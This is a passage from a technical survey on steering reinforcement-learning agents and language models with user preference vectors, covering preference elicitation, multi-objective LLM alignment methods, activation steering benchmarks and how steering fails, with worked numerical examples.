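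*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for larger problems. The program first finds the best policy for each objective alone and has the user pick a favourite among them. It then adds policies whose returns differ strongly from those of the policies already chosen, and uses further comparisons to estimate what each is worth relative to the favourite. For example, if Careful is worth 80 per cent as much to the robot's owner as Fast, then 10 − 8w = 0.8 × (2 + 8w), which gives a speed weight w of 0.58.

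The number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. This efficiency depends on the user always picking the better of two policies when their values differ by more than a small amount ε, and otherwise answering that they are indistinguishable.

### When the answers are inconsistent

Real people contradict themselves. If the owner compares Balanced and Fast ten times and picks Balanced seven times, no weight satisfies all ten inequalities. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes a choice more likely the larger the gap in score:

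probability of choosing a over b = exp(η w · a) / ( exp(η w · a) + exp(η w · b) ).

The factor η represents how consistent the owner's choices are. Under equal weights, Balanced leads Fast by one point, so the owner would choose it 73 per cent of the time if η is 1 and 95 per cent if η is 3. The program finds the weights that make the owner's actual answers most probable. If the owner chose Balanced seven times out of ten, the estimated speed weight would be 0.52 with η at 1 and 0.59 with η at 3. The estimate therefore depends on a guess about the owner's consistency, but the program would select Balanced with either weight.

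*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) shows that when users' answers contain random errors, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to the inverse square of the permitted error in the estimate. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many answers. This result assumes that the answers reflect a single linear weighting, that the compared pairs vary in every direction, and that the errors are random. The last assumption fails when a user can't see near misses in a video clip and so underrates safe trips every time. More answers of that kind only narrow the estimate around the wrong weights.

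### Demonstrations, and a test of all three methods

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tried demonstrations, comparisons and written instructions with a single preference-conditioned policy. The policy controlled a simulated robot that searched homes for an object, with five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe.

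To learn from a demonstration, the program finds the vector under which the trained policy would most probably have taken the same actions as the person. It minimises

− sum over steps of log π( action | state, w ),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. Suppose the delivery robot's policy cuts a corner 60 per cent of the time at a speed weight of 0.8 and 20 per cent of the time at 0.2. An owner who takes the controls and cuts three corners out of four is 13.5 times as likely to do so under the first weight as under the second. The policy itself stays fixed and the program adjusts only the weights, so even one demonstration yields an estimate.

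Inferring the vector from a demonstration assumes that the person drives as the policy would, so someone who is clumsy with the controls will seem not to care about safety. It also requires a policy that responds to the vector, because after preference collapse every vector explains the demonstration equally well. A reversed policy causes less trouble, because the program infers the wrong vector from a fast demonstration, but that vector then makes the robot drive fast. If the weights are inferred from comparisons of returns instead, the reversal is not cancelled out in this way.

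Hwang and colleagues collected input from real users for five scenarios, such as searching quietly at midnight or searching in a hurry. They measured the cosine similarity between the inferred weights and weights set by experts. Participants also chose which of two runs, made for different scenarios, better suited a given scenario, so guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

| Input | Cosine with expert weights | Win rate |
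|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| 50 comparisons of single runs | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two runs | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five runs | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| One written instruction | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Comparing groups of runs worked best. All the runs in a group come from the same preference vector, so two groups differ more clearly than two single runs do. With single runs, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.897 took 500 comparisons.

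A program that ignored the user and always gave all five objectives equal weight would also do fairly well, so the 70.7 per cent similarity from one demonstration is less impressive than it sounds. The cosine similarity between equal weights and any valid vector is at least 1/√5, or 0.45, and it would be 0.63 if the experts had split the weight equally between two objectives. The written instruction may therefore have done no better than equal weights, and 50 comparisons of single runs did worse.

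### Judging the result by what the user loses

The table's two measures, cosine and win rate, also rank the methods differently. The demonstration had twice the cosine of the 50 single comparisons but practically the same win rate, and the instruction had a lower cosine than the demonstration but a higher win rate. Small differences in win rate may be due to chance, but the two measures would not necessarily agree even without chance variation.

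| True speed weight | Inferred speed weight | Cosine | Best policy | Policy received | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 | Balanced | Balanced | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.996 | Balanced | Fast | 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.96 | Balanced | Fast | 1.0 |

The least similar pair of weights costs the owner nothing, because both lie in the same dead zone. The most similar pair selects different policies. A better measure is the utility the user loses:

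utility lost = w* · v* − w* · v(ŵ).

w* is the user's true vector, v* is the best available return vector under w*, ŵ is the inferred vector, and v(ŵ) is the return vector the agent achieves when given ŵ. In the second row, safety falls from 7 to 2, but the loss is small because an owner with that exchange rate gains almost enough speed to make up for it. In the third row, the owner gets one of the two policies they value least.

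*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) makes the same case for a similar measure, relative reward, and points out that its main limitation is covering only the situations the tester has run. A robot that loses nothing on quiet streets might lose a great deal in traffic. To separate loss caused by errors in ŵ from loss caused by poor steering, a tester can also calculate the measure with the best policy for ŵ in place of the agent's own response. Any additional loss from the agent's response comes from poor steering.

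Measuring cosine similarity or lost utility requires the true weights, which exist only in simulation. With real users, the tester can hold back some of their choices and check how many the inferred weights predict. The agreement score from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* similarly needs human preferences but no true reward function. The most direct test is to have users choose between behaviour under their inferred vector and behaviour under equal weights, without telling them which is which.

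### Learning the rewards as well

So far, the scoring functions for speed and safety have been given. In Pb-MORL, the method from *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the program has to learn them from comparisons too. A teacher sees two short clips and a weight vector, and judges which clip is better under that vector. The program uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model with one output per objective to many such judgments, and trains a preference-conditioned policy on that model.

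With Pb-MORL, the user still has to supply the vector afterwards, so the method does not infer what the user wants. The teacher must also be able to judge any pair of clips under any weights without contradicting an earlier answer. Answering "Which is better if speed counts for 0.7 and safety for 0.3?" requires the same skill that people who struggle with sliders lack. The experiments used a scripted teacher that calculated its answers from the true rewards. Each round paired 300 clip comparisons with 10 weight vectors, which required 3,000 answers.

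On most benchmark measures, Pb-MORL with this teacher matched a method that had the true rewards, and it achieved higher expected utility than that method on energy storage and highway driving. The teacher's scripted answers contained no information beyond the true rewards, so the gain must have come from easier training, not from a more accurate model of human preferences.

*LEMUR* requires less work from each person. Each teacher judges clips by their own taste, and the program fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers. The vector then weights the teachers, so it sets trade-offs between people rather than between objectives such as speed and safety. In the trial where the researchers acted as teachers, each gave 200 answers in under 30 minutes. At nine seconds per answer, one round of Pb-MORL would take a person seven and a half hours. In simulation, LEMUR still worked reasonably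 well when up to 15 per cent of answers were wrong. Choosing the questions cleverly helped only modestly, and clip length mattered more.

### "I can't compare them"

An owner who refuses to choose between Fast and Balanced may mean that the two are worth nearly the same, or that one is faster, the other is safer, and there is no rate at which to trade speed for safety. Shao and colleagues would assume the first meaning, which places the speed weight close to 0.625.

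Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat this as a separate answer. Their model allows four: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Let δ be the list of differences between the two outcomes, one per objective. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

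- first better: half the sum of δ
- second better: minus half the sum of δ
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × spread of δ + β

The spread is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean, so it is large when δ differs widely between objectives. For Fast against Balanced, δ is (3, −5), the sum is −2 and the spread is 5.66. With α and γ at 0.5 and β at 0, the owner would answer "incomparable" 78 per cent of the time, "Balanced" 13 per cent, "equal" 8 per cent and "Fast" 2 per cent.

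Drago and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between the model's predicted answers and the expert's real ones. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The other part is proportional to how often the expert answers "incomparable", and more data does not reduce it. This second part arises because the fitting problem is no longer convex, so an optimiser can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall. They have a procedure that finds the best solution for two objectives, but finding it for three or more remains an open problem.

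Even a program that predicts every answer correctly may not identify the objectives. If there are two objectives, the answers identify them except for which is which and how strongly they conflict, but if there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The program can still find the policy that is best for the sum of the objectives, but a slider attached to one of the learned objectives might control a blend of speed, safety and comfort. Pb-MORL avoids this by telling the teacher which weights to use. The theory also assumes that the designer knows the number of objectives and that the expert's utility is linear in known features of the behaviour.

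### From words to weights

Instructions require the least effort from the user. Hwang and colleagues had ChatGPT turn a written request into five weights. Asking it to reason step by step raised the cosine similarity from 0.530 to 0.614, but also adding six worked examples lowered it to 0.482. Small changes in the prompt can therefore matter as much as the user's words.

*MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) uses a similar step for a simulated robot arm. Given "Open the drawer carefully", a language model separates the task, "open the drawer", from the manner, "carefully", which becomes weights of 0.3 on efficiency and 0.7 on safety. The researchers tested five instructions, from "rapidly" through "balanced" to "precisely", and the arm's behaviour shifted steadily from efficient to safe. At the two extremes, it came close to specialists trained for one objective each.

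This shows that the policy follows the numbers it is given, but not that 0.7 is what anyone means by "carefully". The study had no users and did not test the translation from words to numbers separately. The safety reward measures only smooth movement and low energy use, whereas a person who says "carefully" may be worried about breaking the glasses in the drawer. The method assumes "carefully" means the same thing to everyone and for every task.

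An instruction such as "I'm late for work" can call for different driving when merging than at a pedestrian crossing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, therefore gave GPT-5 both the instruction and a description of the traffic scene, from which it inferred weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, along with a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision. The system also learned long-term habits from thirty people who each drove twenty scenarios in a simulator, and in user studies its driving was recognisable as each driver's own style.

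However, these weights shape the rewards during training. On the road, the policy takes the instruction and the driver's profile as input, so the passenger has no vector to inspect or change. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps an explicit preference input, arguing that earlier work on adjusting driving through language was either too slow for real-time use or confined to highly abstract simulations. Wang and colleagues object that systems with this kind of input can't interpret a spoken request. A designer could combine the two approaches by translating the request into a vector once, showing it to the passenger, and letting the fast policy follow it until the passenger speaks again.

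### Preferences that no single vector fits

Hwang and colleagues assume that preferences are linear and do not change. Suppose the robot's owner prefers Balanced on ordinary days but Fast when a customer is waiting. If the program pools equal numbers of both answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives a speed weight of exactly 0.625. At that weight the two options score equally, so the robot may choose either on any day. The program should record the circumstances of each answer and fit a separate vector for each set of circumstances, although this requires more questions.

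Choices can also seem contradictory in the same context, when no weighted sum fits the user's preference. An owner who wants the fastest robot with a safety score of at least 4 will prefer Brisk to both Balanced and Fast. Preferring Brisk to Balanced requires a speed weight above 0.667, but preferring it to Fast requires one below 0.571. If the owner repeats both choices, they are probably not mistakes, and the program should offer a safety limit instead of averaging the answers into a weight. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies* allows for such users by fitting a utility function that need not be a weighted sum.

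Weights on average returns also don't account for risk. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a drive to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise. The drive averages 54 minutes, but a traveller with a flight to catch may sensibly choose a subway ride that always takes an hour.

### Showing the inferred vector for correction

Users can't check an inferred vector by looking at the numbers, so the program needs to preview its results, as it would for a slider. For the robot's owner, the program would show a speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625 and the expected result of (7, 7), with Fast and Careful beside it as alternatives. If the owner picks one of those instead, the program can use that choice as a new comparison to update the range.

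The preview can also include risk. Shao and colleagues prove that a policy can be represented by a few runs, at most one more than the number of objectives, each shown with a frequency chosen so that their weighted average equals the policy's return vector. With two objectives, the owner would watch at most three clips. If one showed a near miss labelled "three trips in ten", the owner could reject a policy whose average safety score had looked acceptable.

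## Steering language models with preference vectors

A preference vector can also steer a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The objectives are traits of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

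The reward is usually a score that a second network, called a reward model, gives to the finished answer. Developers typically train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. With one reward model per trait, each answer gets a list of scores, which the user's weights combine into a single reward. Training also penalises the language model for drifting far from its original version, which keeps the text readable but limits how far any preference vector can move the model.

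### Mixing models, mixing predictions or writing the vector down

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each preference vector. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used 102 GPU hours to train eleven such models, and a user with a different vector would need another training run. Much of the research in 2023 and 2024 focused on methods that require less computation.

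Rewarded soups, from 2023, train one model per objective and then average the models' parameters:

θ(w) = w₁ θ₁ + w₂ θ₂ + …,

where θ₁ stands for the parameters of the first model and w₁ for the user's weight on its objective. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpful model and 0.6 in the harmless one, a user with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 gets 0.5. The mixture runs as fast as a single model. But the ingredients must share an architecture and a starting point, and nothing guarantees that a half-and-half mixture is a good compromise, because training never scored one. A later variant, Bone Soups, trains its ingredients on lopsided mixtures of the objectives instead of on one objective each.

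Multi-objective decoding, from 2024, keeps the models separate and uses the user's weights to average their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, at every token. Suppose that after a risky question the helpful model gives "Sure" a probability of 90 per cent and "Sorry" 10 per cent, while the harmless model gives them 20 and 80 per cent. With equal weights, "Sure" gets 60 per cent. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness raises that to 81 per cent, and a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 34 per cent. The drawback is that every model has to run for every token.

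*MATO* (2026) also works during generation, but it raises the weights of traits that are underrepresented in the answer so far. One setting controls how far the weights may move from the user's vector. If it allows large moves, the user's numbers do little more than set the initial weights.

The third approach writes the desired trade-off into the prompt and needs only one model. Rewards-in-Context (2024) inserts desired reward scores and uses supervised learning on answers labelled with the scores they received, much as Reymond and colleagues did with target returns. Its 2026 successors insert the preference vector and use reinforcement learning, so that the model is trained on the trade-offs it will have to make.

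### Multi-Objective Control

*One Model for All* presents Multi-Objective Control, one of these successors. For each training question, the program picks one of eleven preference vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and places its numbers before the question, each after a marker for its objective. The model answers, the reward models score the answer, and PPO updates the model. One graphics card is enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model.

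The training objective has two parts:

c₁ × (weighted PPO objective) − c₂ × max( 0, MSE(R, p) − φ ).

Here p is the preference vector, R lists the average rewards of the answers given under it, MSE is the mean squared difference between p and R, and φ is a tolerance of 0.1. The first part is linear scalarisation, and the second pulls the rewards towards the numbers in the vector. At every update, the program recalculates c₁ and c₂, which sum to one, to find a balance that improves both parts. It calculates them from the advantages rather than full gradients, so training takes about as much computation as it would with a single reward.

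So the same numbers serve as weights in the first part and as target scores in the second. To make rewards comparable with weights, the program rescales them:

rescaled reward = (reward − mean) / (2 × standard deviation) + 1.

An average answer therefore scores 1 on every trait. Under the vector (0.8, 0.2), the target for the first trait is 0.4 standard deviations below average, and the target for the second is 1.6 below. The penalty applies to an average answer but not to one that hits both targets, even though the average answer is better on both traits. A user who means the vector as an exchange rate would not want this, and only the first part of the objective counteracts it.

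A small demonstration in the paper shows the same ambiguity. A simulated fisherman spends each of 200 steps fishing or gathering wood, and each step yields an item half the time, so the two returns add up to about 100 however the fisherman divides the time. Agents trained on a weighted sum often pursued one objective at the expense of the other, which the paper treats as a failure to follow the vector. But with weights of 0.7 on wood and 0.3 on fish, 100 pieces of wood are worth 70, while 70 pieces of wood and 30 fish are worth only 58. Specialising is therefore the right response if the vector gives weights, while matching the requested proportions, as Multi-Objective Control came close to doing, is right if it gives a target.

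In its language experiments, the paper compared the method with three others, all built on Llama 2 (2023). It measured how closely each method followed the preference weights by using Kendall's rank correlation between those weights and the direction of the reward vector.

| Method | Humour–helpful: correlation | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Harmless–helpful: correlation | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume |
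|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | 1.00 | 14.2 | 1.00 | 10.2 |
| Separate model per vector | 1.00 | 6.8 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.00 | 6.1 | 0.96 | 8.9 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 6.7 | 0.91 | 9.3 |

Separate models tie with the paper's method on controllability, and rewarded soups nearly do, so the table does not support the paper's claim that its controllability is superior to every baseline. The method's clear advantage is in hypervolume, though that comparison is uneven because the separate models covered five vectors and the rest covered eleven. Controllability is measured by rank correlation, so a score of 1.00 does not show how far the results moved.

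With three objectives, the correlations fell to 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. Their average was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. The eleven test vectors were scattered rather than arranged in axis sweeps, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from poor steering.

The target term seems to matter. On a newer model, Qwen2.5, removing it cut the correlation from 0.96 to 0.56 and the hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3. Training on the target term alone gave a correlation of 0.02, so the term helps only when combined with the weighted rewards.

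### Which vectors to train on

Lee, Cho and Park introduced their system, MAESTRO, in October 2026. It starts each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each trait. They mainly study which preference vectors the model should train on. They compared three fixed sampling methods, and the one that favours balanced vectors worked best for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness but worst for humour against helpfulness, so no single method suited both pairs.

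MAESTRO therefore changes the sampling as it trains. It draws vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one setting αᵢ per objective. Small settings favour lopsided vectors, and large ones favour balanced vectors. In each round the program draws eight vectors, scores the model's answers under them, and updates

new αᵢ = old αᵢ × exp( −η × gᵢ ),

where gᵢ estimates how much the average score would rise if αᵢ grew, and η sets the step size. The minus sign shifts practice towards vectors on which the model scores badly.

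Lee and colleagues report paired expected utility, under the name "inner product", as well as the utility of the worst-served vector. These are their results for harmlessness and helpfulness, averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Training (GPU hours) | Average utility | Utility at the worst vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
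| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea (vector built into the network's layers) | 20.4 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

MAESTRO led by a similar margin on humour and helpfulness. On summarising, where the objectives were a good summary and faithfulness to the original post, Panacea and Bone Soups had higher average utility. The two scorers for this task were almost independent, so there was little to trade off. Multi-Objective Control is not among the main baselines, and none of the four measures is a rank correlation, so these figures are not enough to determine whether it or MAESTRO follows user preferences more closely.

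One weakness of the sampling rule is that it favors vectors with low scores, even when those scores cannot be improved. A perfect delivery robot scores 10 at either end of its slider and 7 in the middle, so the rule would keep drawing balanced vectors even though the robot had nothing left to learn there. Comparing each score with the best achievable under the same vector would avoid this, but the best score is usually unknown.

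This model needed training on the vector. Without it, Llama 2 barely changed its answers when given the same prefixes. A model trained on one pair of traits and then given prefixes for another pair covered a range four to five times as wide, which suggests that it had learned something general about how to use the numbers.

### What the scorer rewards

All these results depend on what the reward models measure. Both studies score humour with a classifier that separates humorous from ordinary text, and Lee and colleagues note that it gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long explanations. They wrote the prompt to match, so its description of humour begins "keep it brief and casual", while its description of helpfulness specifies a thorough and detailed response. Part of the measured trade-off between humour and helpfulness may therefore be a trade-off between short and long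 answers. Comparing answers of equal length could test this.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports that answers become more detailed and informative as the weight on helpfulness rises, and describes this as precise control over "output style". That may be accurate, but a user who asks for more helpfulness doesn't necessarily want more text.

Answers at extreme preference weights can score highly and still be poor. With full weight on helpfulness, MAESTRO answers a question about which animals one can hunt for fun by listing deer and ducks. With equal weights, it adds advice about licences and local laws. With full weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer, although hunting is legal in many places. Multi-Objective Control, asked how to get close to a crocodile and told to be purely helpful, suggests approaching slowly or distracting the animal with food. With full weight on humour, it recommends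 a very big hat. The Multi-Objective Control paper presents these answers as matching human expectations, but its evaluation used reward models and no human judges.

It is useful to score the same answers with reward models that weren't used in training. When Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO kept its lead, while Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply, apparently because it had learned to score well on two particular reward models. This check takes little additional compute because it needs no new answers, but two reward models can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Human evaluation is still needed to show whether a user would notice the change and want it.

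### Asking for one change and getting another

Another way around the problem is to test traits that a fixed formula can measure. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts, using verbal requests such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. Because each trait had a numerical score, they could compare the requested change with the actual one and split the error into two parts.

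Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, and the model raises both by 0.3. The steering error is the distance between the requested and actual results, √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction as a share of the requested change, 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Orthogonality, a form of leakage, is the change perpendicular to the requested direction as a share of the total change, 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

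Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the best median orthogonality in the main comparison, 0.72, which means its typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but reduced the side effects only slightly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably don't describe the best current ones.

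Some side effects matched correlations found in ordinary writing. When asked only for harder text, Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.40 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Difficult but informal text is rare, and when a user asks for it, the model tends to produce text closer to the more common formal kind.

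More elaborate prompts did little to fix this. Generating several answers and keeping the closest one helped, which shows that the models could produce better rewrites but seldom did. Chang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, on difficulty and formality only, penalising steering error. The average error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, and almost all of the gain came from better calibration. Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the earlier figure makes the untrained model look better than it was, because the model had copied the text unchanged for 13 per cent of requests and so caused no side effects in those cases.

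Chang and colleagues also report that training almost closed the gap in orthogonality between easier requests, which go with the usual correlation, and harder requests, which go against it. The gap narrowed mainly because results for the easier requests got worse, with orthogonality rising from 0.216 to 0.322. For the harder requests, it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

### A dial inside the network

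Activation steering controls a language model numerically without retraining it. A developer finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, then adds a multiple of that direction to the activity while the model writes. The multiplier directly sets the strength of one trait, whereas a preference vector sets a trade-off between several.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that personality traits grew steadily stronger as the steering multiplier rose. However, its plots omit settings that raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text looks to a language model, by more than 50 per cent. A weak response to steering does not necessarily mean the control is unreliable, because the model may already show the trait strongly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) labels a trait "natural"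 if the model already scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points.

Three benchmarks from 2026 compare activation steering with plain instructions, and the instructions come out well:

- Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two sizes of the model Gemma 2. No activation method expressed the requested concept more strongly than their prompting baseline without also causing more side effects, and side effects generally grew with the strength of steering.
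- Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, varied how specific the request was, from a general attitude such as enthusiasm down to a particular word such as "hooray". On Gemma 2, the best activation method fell from 2.9 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 4 as requests became more specific, while prompting stayed near 3.
- Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested agents that must decide whether to use a tool, ask a question or decline. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method made slightly more correct first decisions than prompting, 42 per cent against 40.5, but did worse on the follow-up, 16 against 24.5.

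The last result shows that testing only an agent's first decision would have led to the wrong choice of method. All three benchmarks used fairly small open models, and most of their comparisons test whether a concept appears rather than whether a trade-off between traits matches a preference vector.

A newer use of activation steering does not require the user to name traits. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) compare the network's activity before and after a user asks for changes, average the difference over many conversations, and add it to the network's activity when the model answers a new question. With Qwen3-8B, the best version gained 241 Elo points, which would mean winning about 80 per cent of direct comparisons. But both the users and the judge were language models, and the resulting direction is a long list of numbers that people cannot read or edit.

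### Numbers in an ordinary prompt

Consumer assistants mostly take preferences as words or presets. By the end of 2025, for instance, ChatGPT let users choose a personality and make traits such as warmth stronger or weaker, but they adjusted each trait separately and could not use these settings to weight one against another. Users can also type numerical preferences into the conversation, and recent models may act on them without special training.

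Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this on emergency triage. They gave models 1,248 descriptions of patients and stated how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. These numbers are true weights. If a missed emergency is k times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer a patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

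1 / (1 + k).

At a ratio of ten to one, the threshold is about 9 per cent. The researchers used separate queries to ask for each patient's probability of needing emergency care and for a decision. They then calculated which ratio best explained the decisions and compared it with the requested ratio, so the test measured both the size and direction of the response.

GPT-5.4 matched the requested ratios closely over most of the range, even with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek V4 models did so only when they reasoned before answering; otherwise, they barely responded to the requested ratio. Claude Fable 5 always moved in the right direction but by less than requested, especially at the extremes. When the prompt stated no ratio, the implied ratio varied with the model and the amount of reasoning, so omitting the ratio does not give a neutral setting.

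These models followed the requested preferences much more closely than Llama 2 did, but their task was also easier, with one trade-off and a yes-or-no decision. The recovered ratios also depend on the models' own probabilities, which were mostly poorly calibrated. A model could follow the requested ratio exactly and still miss too many emergencies because it underestimates the danger. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital collect a modest number of cases that its own doctors have reviewed, and use them to find which ratio to enter to get the balance of errors it wants. For a given model, that ratio may differ from the one the doctors have in mind.

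## What happens when steering fails, and how to limit the harm

Users see only an agent's behaviour, so it makes sense to group steering failures by how they appear to the user. A control may do nothing, work backwards, change behaviour abruptly, disturb other behaviour, or make the agent lose its basic competence. Researchers have measured all five, mostly as lost points, falls or failed tasks in simulation. The harms in the last column of the table are inferred from those results.

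| What the user meets | Measured so far | Harm that is only argued for |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Simulated driving agents almost ignored nine preferences | A passenger relies on caution that the car never adds |
| Reverse response | A Snake agent tended to eat fewer remains as their weight rose | An owner who asks for more safety gets less, and asks again |
| Sudden jump | In Deep Sea Treasure, 100 evenly spaced weight vectors gave only two outcomes, both extreme | A small adjustment brings driving that the owner has never seen |
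| Side effect | A humanoid's energy control affected the other objectives more, on average, than energy | A user corrects one fault and causes another |
| Loss of the basic task | A four-legged robot fell, mostly near extreme vectors | A robot drops its load or falls on somebody |

A control that has no effect is worse than a reversed one, because it is harder to notice and the user can't compensate for it. With patience, a user can learn to turn a reversed control the other way.

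### Obeying the vector and abandoning the task

An agent can follow the user's weights and still fail at its basic task. Nguyen (2018), in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, trained agents on mountain car, a test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car lost one point for each time step, each backward acceleration and each forward acceleration, and a run lasted at most 100 steps. Nguyen tried six weight vectors for these three penalties. Under the three that put no weight on time, the agents learned to leave the engine off and stay in the valley.

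Under those weights, staying put is the best policy, because a car that never accelerates incurs no penalty that counts. The designer assumes the car should get out, but only the time penalty encoded that goal.

Nguyen's conclusion was that a time weight set too low can cause the problem. All three vectors had a time weight of exactly zero, but a positive weight may not be enough either. Suppose that escaping takes 60 steps with the engine on throughout, and that the two kinds of acceleration share the remaining weight equally. With a weight of w on time, staying put costs 100w, and escaping costs

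60w + 60 × (1 − w) / 2 = 30 + 30w.

Escaping scores better than staying parked only if the weight w is above 0.43, so a user who sets w to 0.4 gets a car that stays parked. Better training would not help, because a better agent would find the parked solution more reliably.

Newer evidence comes from *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which users steer a robot arm beyond its usual behaviour. The arm, which can already do a task, produces a batch of runs. The user picks their favourites, and the program retrains the arm to exaggerate whatever sets those runs apart. Each round moves the behaviour a little further. The results show what gets worse when a user steers the arm far from its original behaviour. They do not measure how closely the arm follows a weight vector, because the user never enters one.

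In the main simulations, a formula took the place of the user. Steering made the arm lift a bowl 65 per cent higher than before and push a plate 106 per cent farther. In most of these experiments, the success rate stayed above 90 per cent through the early rounds, which produced about half of the total change. Steering harder lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 per cent. In a separate test, where the arm had to approach an object by a detour, success fell to roughly 30 per cent.

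The arm in the detour test had started with almost no variety in its movements, with detours averaging 1.90 centimetres and a standard deviation of 0.022. Rho and colleagues suspected that this was the cause, so they trained two arms to carry a bowl at an average height of 15 centimetres. The first arm's demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres, and the second's from 14 to 16. After steering, the first arm reached about 24 centimetres and still succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. The second reached about 20 centimetres and succeeded about half the time.

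If the same holds for preference-conditioned agents, a designer should train on a wider range of preference vectors than users can enter. The loss does not always occur. On a real robot arm, Rho and colleagues raised the carrying height from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, and the success rate stayed above 90 per cent in most rounds.

### A limit that an agent cannot keep one step at a time

Some agents fail because of how they choose actions. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a small problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment, with three possible routes in each direction.

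| Route | Outward: success | Outward: average time | Return: success | Return: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The user wants the fastest policy that completes at least 88 per cent of missions. The best choice is to go out by the direct route and return by the indirect one. This succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 time units on average, because one ship in ten never makes the return trip.

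A value-based agent estimates the returns of each action in its current state and takes the action that looks best there. On the far planet, the direct route home succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which satisfies the limit, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent always flies home directly. Only the indirect route out is then acceptable, since flying out directly would bring total success down to 81 per cent and teleporting out would bring it down to 76.5. The agent therefore goes out indirectly and returns directly. This policy also succeeds 90 per cent of the time but takes 19.9 units, so the best policy Pareto-dominates it.

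The user permits up to 12 failures per 100 missions, counting those that fail on the way out. At the far planet, the agent has no information about how many of these failures happen on the outward trip. Nearly all of the permitted failures happen on the way home, so the agent has to be over-cautious on the way out. Giving the agent a record of its rewards so far does not help, because every ship that reaches the far planet has collected the same success reward, zero.

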